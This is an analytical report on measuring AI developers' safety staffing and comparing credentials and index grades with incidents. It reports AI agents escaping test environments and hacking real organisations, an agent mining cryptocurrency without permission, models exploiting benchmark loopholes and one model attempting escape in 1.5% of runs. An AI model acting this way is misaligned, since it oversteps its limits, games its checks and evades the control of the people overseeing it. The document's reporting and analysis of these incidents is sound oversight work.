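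The figures come from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm that the columnist approached after the companies refused to supply their own. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. It defined this work broadly, including efforts to align models with human values, keep them secure and stop them from harming users' mental health. It also counted people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and bug bounty participants, who are paid to report flaws and often aren't employees.

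Glass.ai could therefore have counted too many people. It could also have counted too few, as the column acknowledges, since plenty of engineers don't describe their work online. The two errors pull in opposite directions:

true number = number found × share of them who qualify / share of all qualifying staff found

If 80% of the 373 really work on safety, and the search found 60% of all safety staff, the true number is about 497, or 4.5% of 11,000. Those percentages are invented, because the column includes no error rates. Someone could estimate the second percentage from an independent list, such as people named on recent safety papers. If 50 of those people still work at Anthropic and 30 of them are on Glass.ai's list, the estimate is 60%. That would probably be too high for the rest of the safety staff, because people who publish papers are easier to find online.

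OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said Glass.ai's estimates were too low, but again gave no figures. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 safety staff "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team, and xAI didn't reply.

The objection is plausible, given how Glass.ai collected the data, but the companies could have quickly corrected the number from payroll records, at least for people who work only on safety. The column also doesn't give Anthropic's total workforce, so even the count of 119 can't be converted to a share. It would be 4% of 3,000 employees or 2.4% of 5,000.

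### How the definition moves the share

The table starts from Glass.ai's figures and changes one thing at a time.

| Assumption | Safety staff | All staff counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass.ai's estimate | 373 | 11,000 | 3.4% |
| The search missed half of the safety staff | 746 | 11,000 | 6.8% |
| Only technical employees count in the total, and they are half of it | 373 | 5,500 | 6.8% |
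| The companies hire 3,000 sales staff | 373 | 14,000 | 2.7% |
| Only technical safety researchers count | 85 | 11,000 | 0.8% |

The 85 in the last row comes from an informal 2025 estimate of about 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These are rough guesses, and the OpenAI figure looks too low because OpenAI has since named eight technical safety subteams and projects, which would average fewer than two people each. The shares in the table range from 0.8% to 6.8%, and a journalist could justify citing almost any of them.

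The same informal estimate put the whole field at about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 on technical safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other work. It mostly counted people at organisations known for AI safety, so it missed many academics who do similar research but don't call it AI safety. It also listed one organisation twice, with different staff numbers. Glass.ai's count of 373 can't be added to this total because the two counts overlap and use different definitions.

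Hiring salespeople lowers the share of staff who work on safety, even if no one leaves a safety team. The four companies would have to add about 100 safety staff to keep the share at 3.4% after hiring 3,000 salespeople. If they added only 50, the share would fall to 3% even though their safety teams had grown by 13%, so either a decline or an increase could be reported truthfully.

A fall in safety staff per employee caused by hiring salespeople would still matter, because salespeople bring in customers, and more customers create more chances for harm. A team of 100 that oversaw 10 million agent sessions last year and oversees 50 million this year is probably more stretched, unless better tools have made up the difference. Safety staff per million sessions would be a more useful ratio than safety staff per employee for judging how stretched a team is.

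### Job advertisements

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reports that sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions over about a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. In early March 2026, research roles made up 12% of open positions at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

These figures don't include a separate share for safety, and some safety roles may be counted under research, engineering or policy. Vacancies show only the jobs a company wants to fill, so a low research share doesn't mean that researchers are leaving. Denain and Hutcheson add that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

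*What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an unsigned online tally from May 2026, lists 58 "Trust & Safety" openings at OpenAI. It also lists 195 sales-related openings, or 29% of the total, which implies about 670 openings overall and a Trust & Safety share of about 9%.

That is well above Glass.ai's 3.4%, but the comparison is poor. Trust and safety departments at technology companies often handle abusive accounts, content rules and user reports. This work prevents harm, but the people who do it may play no part in testing whether a new model can escape from a test environment. The tally also comes with the explanation that OpenAI's openings are due to the demands of government contracts, which a list of vacancies can't establish.

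### What developers report about themselves

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed developers directly for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked them to describe each team focused mainly on technical safety research and give its approximate number of full-time researchers and research engineers, counting each person once, under their main team. This question was much more precise than Glass.ai's and would have made the answers fairly easy to compare.

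Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, reporting "10+" technical staff in a Safety Center that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work but gave no headcounts. The published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind, but the table contains at least one mistake, since the answer to a neighbouring question about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro appears under both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

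According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), five of the nine companies in the index completed the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. The five that did could skip any question and knew the institute planned to publish their answers.

Only xAI and Z.ai gave numbers for their safety staff in the July and December 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. In the July edition, xAI reported three people on a team that combined long-term research with model improvements, and one person on product safety. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, said its figure was confidential, and OpenAI listed areas of work. In the December edition, Z.ai reported 20 to 30 people. OpenAI and Anthropic described their teams without numbers, while xAI and Google DeepMind appear to have left the question blank.

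Z.ai's answers in December 2025 and July 2026 covered different teams, so the apparent drop of half or more doesn't show that it cut its safety staff. The earlier answer covered three teams, including one for post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model's behaviour after its initial training. Post-training also makes models more useful, so some of those people were probably not safety researchers. The later answer covered only the Safety Center and gave its size as "10+", which could mean 11 or 30. The answers are too inconsistent to compare Z.ai's safety staffing across those seven months, let alone with Anthropic's.

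The companies that gave numbers in these surveys were xAI and Z.ai, neither of which was among the index's top three. Anthropic and OpenAI gave none. Economists have a reason to expect more openness. If customers assume the worst about a company that stays silent, the company with the largest safety team should publish its number. The next largest should then publish too, to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and so on.

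One likely reason a developer might not publish its count of safety staff is that hardly anyone penalizes companies for withholding it. Another is that without a common definition, a company that counts strictly will look worse than one that counts loosely. A number can also look low even if it is higher than every rival's. If Anthropic announced that 5% of its staff worked on safety, some headlines would focus on the 95% who didn't.

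### Counts of research papers

Published papers are easier to count than safety staff. The 2026 index includes a tally of published work that could plausibly help avert large-scale risks from AI, such as research into how models work internally and tests for dangerous capabilities. Zach Stein-Perlman compiled most of the tally for his project AI Lab Watch, and the Future of Life Institute extended it to the end of May 2026.

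| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The tally contains no papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, although Z.ai says it has at least ten safety staff. People who build safeguards for a product may never publish anything, so a ranking by papers would not count them.

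Shares would be a worse measure than the counts used here, because developers have good commercial reasons to keep quiet about research that makes their models more capable and fewer reasons to hide safety research. For example, a company with 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects might publish 80% of its safety projects and 5% of its capability projects. It would release 16 safety papers and four capability papers, so 80% of its papers would be about safety although only 20% of its projects were.

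Google DeepMind publishes many papers on subjects such as biology, which lowers the safety share of its papers but doesn't show that it neglects the safety of its language models. A search of only Anthropic's main research page would miss many of its safety posts, which appear only on a separate alignment website.

Papers also appear long after the work begins, so counts based on them can lag behind changes in staffing. OpenAI's count peaked at 12 in 2024, the year its best-known safety team disbanded.

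### The 20% pledge and the end of two teams

Comparing a developer's safety staff count with its own earlier counts can avoid some of the problems with definitions. If a search always finds 60% of a company's safety staff, a fall in the count from 120 to 90 still means that the staff has shrunk by about a quarter. No consistent series of counts exists for the leading developers, but a few publicly known staffing changes are easier to interpret than the totals.

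In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to research how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The announcement promised 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. If OpenAI's total supply later grew tenfold, the whole pledge would amount to 2% of it. Mint describes the pledge more broadly, as a promise to use 20% of the company's computing power on safety research.

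Pledges of computing power are useful because safety researchers often need to run experiments on large models to test their ideas. Ten researchers with plenty of computing power may achieve more than 50 who have to wait for it. A company would also find it hard to inflate the figure by changing job titles, though it could still define safety experiments too broadly.

Within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team, and both of its leaders had left. In public posts about his resignation in May 2024, Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. He was in a position to know, but he was also in a dispute with his employer. Outsiders don't have the usage records that would show how much of the 20% the team received.

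OpenAI said at the time that it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its other research. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this from winding the work down. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute was still urging OpenAI to rebuild its lost safety team capacity. A year later, in its survey answer, OpenAI named two leaders and listed areas such as monitoring models' reasoning, testing for dangerous capabilities and automating alignment research. The work continues, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it has as many people or as much computing power as in 2023.

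In February 2026 OpenAI also dissolved its mission alignment team, a small group that mainly helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. Its closure probably matters less for technical safety than the team's name suggests, and a list of dissolved safety teams would be misleading if it gave this team the same weight as Superalignment.

### Resignations and dismissals

Two researchers resigned early in 2026 and publicly criticised their employers. Zoe Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, warned that the company was optimising its models to keep users engaged at the expense of their welfare. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Mint cites both resignations as signs that the companies' talk of responsibility seems insincere.

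Some safety staff would leave even if they all thought their employer was careful. If 15% of the 373 people in Glass.ai's count left each year, that would be 56 departures, or about one a week. Most would go unnoticed, because the reason would be a better offer, a new baby or a move to another city. Reporters hear about the people who protest, so news stories can't be used to work out why staff usually leave.

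Protest resignations are still informative because a researcher who leaves a well-paid job and criticises the company gives up money and perhaps future job offers. That makes the criticism harder to dismiss than an anonymous complaint. In Spence's terms, such a resignation is a signal that contented employees would have little reason to send. How much it reveals depends on what the person says. Hitzig's warning is easier to check than Sharma's because it concerns a particular aim, while Sharma's words, at least as the column quotes them, describe a general pressure and no particular decision.

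A lack of protest from departing staff is weaker evidence about a company's safety work than protest would be. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what people may say about the company. People who leave under such an agreement may keep quiet even if they have concerns about the company's safety work.

Dismissals should be counted separately from resignations because the employer decides on them. An employee might object to a product and lose her job two months later, with the company citing misconduct and the employee calling it retaliation. An outsider would need the internal records to know who was right. Anyone who adds her case to a list of protest resignations is assuming that the company retaliated. If she did lose her job for objecting, that would be more worrying than a resignation, because her colleagues would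 learn to keep their objections to themselves.

Headcount does not reliably reflect either kind of departure. If a company loses an experienced head of safeguards and hires two recent graduates, its safety headcount rises by one.

### Is safety embedded across teams?

In reply to the Glass.ai estimate, Anthropic said that safety is embedded in all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". There is a good argument for this approach. An engineer who limits what a coding agent can delete is doing safety work, whatever her title, and she can do it while the product is still being designed. A reviewer in a separate department might not see the agent until a week before launch, when changes are harder to make. HSE's staff indicator for chemical plants similarly concerns the competence of the people doing the work.

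Safety work embedded in other roles can also be substantial, and a LinkedIn search would not find it. If 4,000 engineers spend 5% of their time on safety, that is equivalent to 200 full-time staff. Adding them to Glass.ai's count of 373 would raise the safety share from 3.4% to 5.2%.

Two examples in the column support Anthropic more than its critics, because they show that small teams can have a large effect, which makes headcount a worse measure of safety work. According to the column, one person was the main author of the constitution, the 84-page document that sets out how Claude should behave, and a core team of about a dozen people did most of Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. The columnist offers these as evidence that companies put few people behind their most admired projects. But a dozen people is 0.3% of a workforce of about 4,000, and that team transformed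 a field of biology.

A careless developer can say that safety is everyone's job as easily as a careful one can, so the claim alone doesn't distinguish them. Developers also tend to drop commitments like 5% of an engineer's time in the month before a launch. A full-time safety researcher may be ignored, but her manager can't reassign her hours to a new feature without someone noticing.

Embedding safety staff in product teams can also make it harder for them to object. An embedded safety engineer probably learns about problems earlier, but she may report to the manager whose bonus depends on shipping the product. Boeing's authorised representatives were embedded in this way, and many felt undue pressure. Companies can reduce the problem by having embedded staff report to someone outside the product team, as lawyers and finance staff often do.

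Anthropic has published more safety research than any other company in the index's tally, which takes deliberate effort. The papers come largely from the teams it names in the survey, such as interpretability and alignment science, so they are evidence of strong specialist teams. Anthropic's claim may well be true, but the papers don't show what happens in the teams that build and sell products, which is what the argument is about.

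### What developers could disclose

To make its count of safety staff more credible, a developer could start by reporting how many people work full time on safety, how many spend more than half their time on it and how many spend less, with a short description of the work. It could follow the survey's rule of counting each person once. Separating technical research, product safeguards, security and content moderation would let readers apply their own definition of safety work. The total might still look small, but critics would have an actual count to assess.

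Companies can reasonably worry that rivals would use staff counts to poach employees or guess at their plans. But the number of staff in each function reveals much less than job advertisements do. Denain and Hutcheson inferred from OpenAI's vacancies that it was developing a portable device with a camera.

Reporting lines would show whether embedded safety staff have any independence. A simple chart would be enough if it showed who sets a safety engineer's pay, who can move her to other work, and whether that person also has a launch date to meet. An auditor could check the chart against employment records.

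Developers should report how much computing power their safety teams used, along with the company's total for the same period. OpenAI's pledge shows why the total matters, since 20% of the computing power a company had in 2023 could be a tiny share of what it has now. Quarterly reports would also show whether developers postpone safety experiments while training a new model. An exact total might be commercially sensitive, but a percentage would reveal less.

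Former employees quoted in the March 2026 column said they had rarely seen a company hold back a model over safety concerns. A developer could respond by publishing how many releases its safety staff reviewed in a year, how many they objected to, and whether executives delayed those releases or overruled the staff. Readers would learn more from this record than from any headcount. A record with no objections would be ambiguous, because every release might have been ready or staff might have been afraid to object.

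A developer can disclose who holds formal authority even in a year without disputes. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group, and says it remains unclear which body within Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Google DeepMind could clarify this in one sentence without revealing how many people it employs.

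## AI developers' incident record compared with their credentials and staffing

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Outsiders can compare the developers' certificates and staff counts with these incidents and with a growing number of lawsuits over harm to users. The comparison is rough because developers differ in how many tests they run and how much they disclose.

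### Break-ins during tests

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered its systems. The intruder turned out to be a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had left the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) dates the intrusion to 11 to 13 July and reports that OpenAI noticed it only after it was over and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI later admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

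Anthropic then checked its records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs for similar cases and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. WTOP News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the earliest dated from April and that two of the organisations had not noticed. An error in the test environment had given the models internet access they should not have had. One model mistook a real company for a fictional target in its exercise. Another stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

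On 5 August, Meta disclosed a break-in. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, report that the break-in involved Irregular, an outside company that tests models for Meta, and that Irregular traced it to the same fault as Anthropic's cases. Two developers therefore had incidents partly because they used the same contractor. A customer would not have learned about a fault in Irregular's test environment from either developer's certificates or staff counts.

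The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this failure differed from the break-ins disclosed in July.

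NPR names Anthropic and Meta as other developers whose systems have hacked into places they shouldn't have. It doesn't name Google, which is only weak evidence that Google's agents have never done so. An OpenAI spokesperson said every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

More OpenAI cases came out in September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, lists the leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users, a breach of an Australian government website and attempts to hack other sites, including some belonging to the US government. Unnamed sources also told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour. Besides break-ins, that number includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies tried to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm.

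California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI told its investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. As IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out, this doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded, and no court has tested the allegations. The state also alleges that an agent escaped on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

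### Harm to users and the public

Grok, xAI's chatbot, caused one of the largest known cases of harm to the public. In January 2026 it was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on X, according to evidence that the Future of Life Institute compiled for its AI Safety Index. Researchers separately estimated that it made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of which depicted children. xAI at first blamed users. It later announced technical restrictions, but investigators found that people could still make such images in the Grok app and post them on X.

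OpenAI faces several lawsuits over deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death and that OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that they ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. Google was a defendant in five suits over chatbots from another company, Character.AI. The parties settled those suits in 2026. Google also faces a suit over the suicide of a man who had used its own chatbot, Gemini. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times.

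OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account eight months before its owner killed eight people in a 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Twelve employees had reportedly seen an imminent risk in the conversations and recommended telling the police. OpenAI didn't, and later said that the account had not met its threshold of a credible or imminent plan. If the reports are right, hiring more reviewers would not have helped, because employees had already identified the risk. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police.

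Other cases are harder to attribute. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. The state had also accused Meta of letting minors use chatbots for romantic and sexual purposes, but the verdict covered its platforms generally, so the penalty doesn't measure harm from its AI. The most serious allegation involving Anthropic is that the US military may have used Claude in targeting a school in Minab, Iran, where a strike killed at least 175 people. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and its chief executive said he did not know how the military had used Claude.

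### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's index grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven reviewers read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

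The index's 37 indicators do not include certificates or headcounts, so its assessment of the companies is partly independent of both. However, reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba slightly higher grades in another domain for having dedicated safety teams.

The closest thing in the index to a comparison of safeguards with outcomes is the governance grade beside the grade for current harms.

| Developer | Governance and accountability | Current harms |
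|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Companies with better governance grades tend to have better grades for harms. The rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, is about 0.83. Much of that correlation comes from the top three companies, and among the other six it is only about 0.35. Of those six, Z.ai does much better on harms than on governance, and Meta does somewhat worse on harms than on governance.

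This is weak evidence that good governance prevents harm, partly because one panel graded both domains. A reviewer impressed by Anthropic's whistleblowing policy may interpret an ambiguous incident more generously, which would produce a correlation even if governance had no effect. Grades from reviewers who graded only one of the two domains would help check for this, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Axios notes that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the index penalises developers who let customers download their models and add their own safeguards.

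Only one of the nine indicators used to grade current harms covers the record of major incidents. Four are benchmarks, which are standard tests of how a model responds. Three cover privacy, watermarks and protection against customers removing a model's safeguards, and one covers military use. The institute says its approach probably understates the extent of harm.

Benchmarks can also rank developers differently depending on the hazard. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a set of 17 tests that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. In one test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes to get a good score in 62.8% of cases, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8%. In a test of hidden malicious instructions, attackers succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 2.3% of the time. Part of the difference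 may come from testing two different Google models, but a buyer who looked at only one test could misjudge Google.

Test results and incidents can also diverge, as OpenAI's low score for exploiting loopholes shows. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to improve their performance on a test. GPT-6.2 Astra is a later model and may behave better, but a benchmark with 25 scenarios can't establish how thousands of agents will behave in a new environment. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers also find safeguards difficult to evaluate under realistic conditions because models change so quickly.

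An F can mean that reviewers had little evidence. Reviewers based their governance grades for Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral largely on an absence of evidence, and some noted that these companies also had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Z.ai's mismatch between governance and harms could therefore come from disclosing little about its governance, having few users, or both.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta had disclosed a break-in, so its grades are a sort of forecast for the following months. Anthropic, which had the highest grade, later reported three break-ins. The previous edition ranked xAI fourth in December 2025, shortly before the Grok images appeared, and xAI fell to seventh in the next edition. These two cases are a good reason not to treat the index's ranking as a forecast, though they don't show that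 the index is useless as one.

### Nine developers side by side

This table combines the signs with the incidents. "Unknown" means that no reliable public figure or register settles the matter. It doesn't mean zero.

| Developer | Certificates and audit reports | Safety staff estimate | Index grade | Known incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001 | 119 | C+ | Three break-ins; unauthorised actions in a British government test |
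| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 27001, SOC 2 | Part of a joint 254 | C | Hugging Face and other intrusions; lawsuits over deaths |
| Google DeepMind | ISO/IEC 42001 for parts of Google's AI operations | Part of a joint 254 | C | Lawsuits over deaths; break-ins unknown |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | D+ | One break-in; allegations about chatbots and minors |
| Z.ai | Unknown | "10+" on product safety, by its own account | D- | Collected more user data than users had authorised |
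| Alibaba Cloud | Unknown | Unknown | D- | An agent mined cryptocurrency without permission |
| xAI | Unknown | Part of a joint 254 | F | Mass production of sexualised images |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | F | Left a database with over a million records open |
| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown | F | Hackers stole source code |

The staff estimates for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI come from Glass.ai, which counted 373 people, 119 at Anthropic and 254 at the other three companies combined. The three developers known to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also have the best index grades, and two of them had break-ins.

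Combining these rows into a score would be a mistake. The last column mixes failures of containment, failures to protect users and attacks by outsiders, and nobody has a sensible way to weigh stolen source code against millions of abusive images. Scoring an unknown certificate as zero would also penalise a company merely for not advertising one. The scope of certificates is another problem, since it isn't clear that OpenAI's covers the internal research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

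### Did the credentials fail?

Well-ranked developers had some of the worst incidents, but this would show that their certificates and high grades were worthless only if a certificate promised that no such incident could happen. If a certificate is only supposed to make incidents less likely, judging it requires knowing how often similar developers without it have them, and the table doesn't give those rates. Meta, whose certificates are unknown, had a break-in through the same contractor's fault as Anthropic.

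Developers also differ in their exposure to incidents. A model that can't exploit a weak password won't break into a company even if someone leaves it connected to the internet, so developers with more capable models face a danger that others don't yet face. They also run many tests. Anthropic had three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about 21 per million (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 62). A developer that had the same rate and was no more careful would have about a 90% chance of seeing no incidents in 5,000 runs.

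Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes the incidents were independent, but Anthropic's shared a cause. OpenAI and Meta have not published comparable figures for test runs, so outsiders cannot calculate their incident rates.

Mills's sources said that Anthropic and other companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small share of bad behaviour produces many episodes. Anthropic reported, for example, that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment. The model could not complete the experiment's tasks without escaping, so the rate would presumably be lower in ordinary use. A developer that never ran such an experiment would have no escape attempts from it to report.

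Exposure only partly excuses a developer's incidents, because the developer chooses how many dangerous tests to run, whether to switch off a model's safeguards for them and how carefully to check the environment first. Dividing incidents by test runs shows how careful a developer is per run, but the 141,003 runs in which nothing similar happened do not reduce the harm to an organisation whose database a model has copied.

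Some of the failures were also basic. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many people in cybersecurity would see Anthropic's error as "sloppy" (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). Security companies routinely test dangerous tools in isolated environments, and their customers expect the isolation to work. A management system should help with this sort of problem by making someone responsible for checking a contractor's set-up and reading the logs. The incidents therefore count against the idea that a certificate guarantees competent basic controls, but they don't show whether certified developers have fewer or more failures than they would have had without certification.

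### Does disclosure show safety?

Developers' defenders can reply that reporting an incident is itself a sign of care, because a careless company would not have looked for it or would have kept quiet. The number of publicly known incidents depends on all three steps:

public count = actual incidents × share the developer finds × share of those it discloses

Suppose Developer A has 30 incidents, finds 90% of them and discloses 90% of those, while Developer B has 100, finds 40% and discloses 20% of those. The public will know of about 24 incidents at A and 8 at B, although B had more than three times as many incidents as A.

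A developer can have many more incidents than the public knows about. If California is right about OpenAI, the public knew of about a third of the cases OpenAI had counted for investigators, though some of the others may have been minor or still under review. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official quoted by Gallagher and colleagues, made the same point about Anthropic's audit, saying, "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them."

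But a developer with a disclosed incident isn't necessarily safer than one without. In an invented example, 30 of 100 developers with strong safety have a break-in, and 27 of those disclose it. Of 100 developers with weak safety, 80 have a break-in, and 32 of those disclose it.

| What an outsider learns | Strong developers | Weak developers | Probability of strong safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 100 | 50% |
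| The developer disclosed a break-in | 27 | 32 | 46% |
| The developer had a break-in and hid it | 3 | 48 | 6% |
| No break-in is publicly known | 73 | 68 | 52% |

In this example, honesty after a break-in is a much better sign than concealment, but it does not quite make up for the break-in. An outsider usually can't tell a developer that hid a break-in from one that never had any, so both appear in the last row. To reward candour, an outsider needs another way to find hidden cases, such as a court's power to demand records.

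How a disclosure came about also affects how much it shows about a developer's candour. OpenAI could hardly have concealed the Hugging Face break-in, because the victim had already announced it. Anthropic's report is better evidence of candour, because two of the three organisations had noticed nothing and Anthropic had more choice about disclosing. However, Anthropic carried out its audit only after OpenAI's disclosure, and by then at least one break-in had gone undetected for about three months. Alibaba's firewall, rather than its research team, caught the agent that was mining cryptocurrency, and the researchers described the episode in their own paper.

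### What nine companies can and can't show

Even with perfect data, nine developers would be too few to settle much. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the companies on two measures, such as safety staff and incident rates, and compares the ranks. When there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies. With nine companies, the denominator is 720. Two unrelated rankings would give a Σd² of 120 on average, which makes ρ zero. For a result to be significant at the usual 5% level, ρ has to reach about 0.7, so Σd² can't be above 36. A moderate relationship will usually fall short of that.

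If the true correlation were 0.5, for example, a comparison of nine developers would find a significant result only about one time in five. Researchers would need around 29 developers, more than there are at the frontier, for an 80% chance of detecting it, and far more if the incident data were noisy. The four companies in Glass.ai's count are too few for any result to be significant at the usual 5% threshold. Four companies can be ordered in 24 ways, so a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by luck 2 times in 24, or about 8% of the time.

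The correlation of 0.83 between the index's grades for governance and harms is statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a significance test can't rule out that the panel's general opinion of each company affected both grades.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, at least for parts of their operations, so holding one can't explain any difference between their incident records. More precise incident data would not solve this problem, because a correlation between certification and incidents can't be calculated when all three companies are certified.

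If the other six developers in the table turn out to have no certificate, researchers could compare them with the three that do. The difference would be statistically significant only if the certified developers took the top three places for safety, took the bottom three, or missed either by one place. Even then, it might be due to something other than the certificate, such as money, because the three certified companies also have large commercial businesses.

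### Staff who arrive after an incident

Staffing figures can change because of the incidents they are supposed to predict. On 31 August, a month after reporting its three break-ins, Anthropic announced new rules for outside testers and changes to its containment and monitoring. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company was also temporarily reassigning 150 product engineers to work primarily on security.

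If all 150 engineers counted as safety staff, Anthropic's total would rise from Glass.ai's 119 to 269. A comparison of developers that autumn would then make safety staff look ineffective, because Anthropic added the engineers after the break-ins, like the factory that hires a safety officer in December after a bad year. If Anthropic then has a year without break-ins, the engineers will look effective, though the repaired test environments might be the reason.

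The move may well be sensible, since people who know the products should be good at finding weaknesses in them. But the engineers are on secondment, so they could return to their old work once attention fades, and a search of LinkedIn profiles might never show that they had moved. A test of whether staffing predicts incidents should therefore use counts from before the incidents. Glass.ai's estimate suits this purpose better than a later count would, because it appeared in March 2026, a month before Anthropic's earliest known break-in.

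Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies, reported in late 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings and given each a different reason. OpenAI later said there had been a larger breach of trust but didn't explain it, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the dismissals began with a leak investigation. The dismissals would barely change OpenAI's headcount, and outsiders can't judge whether they were justified. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, and the court may use the company's internal records to test that allegation.
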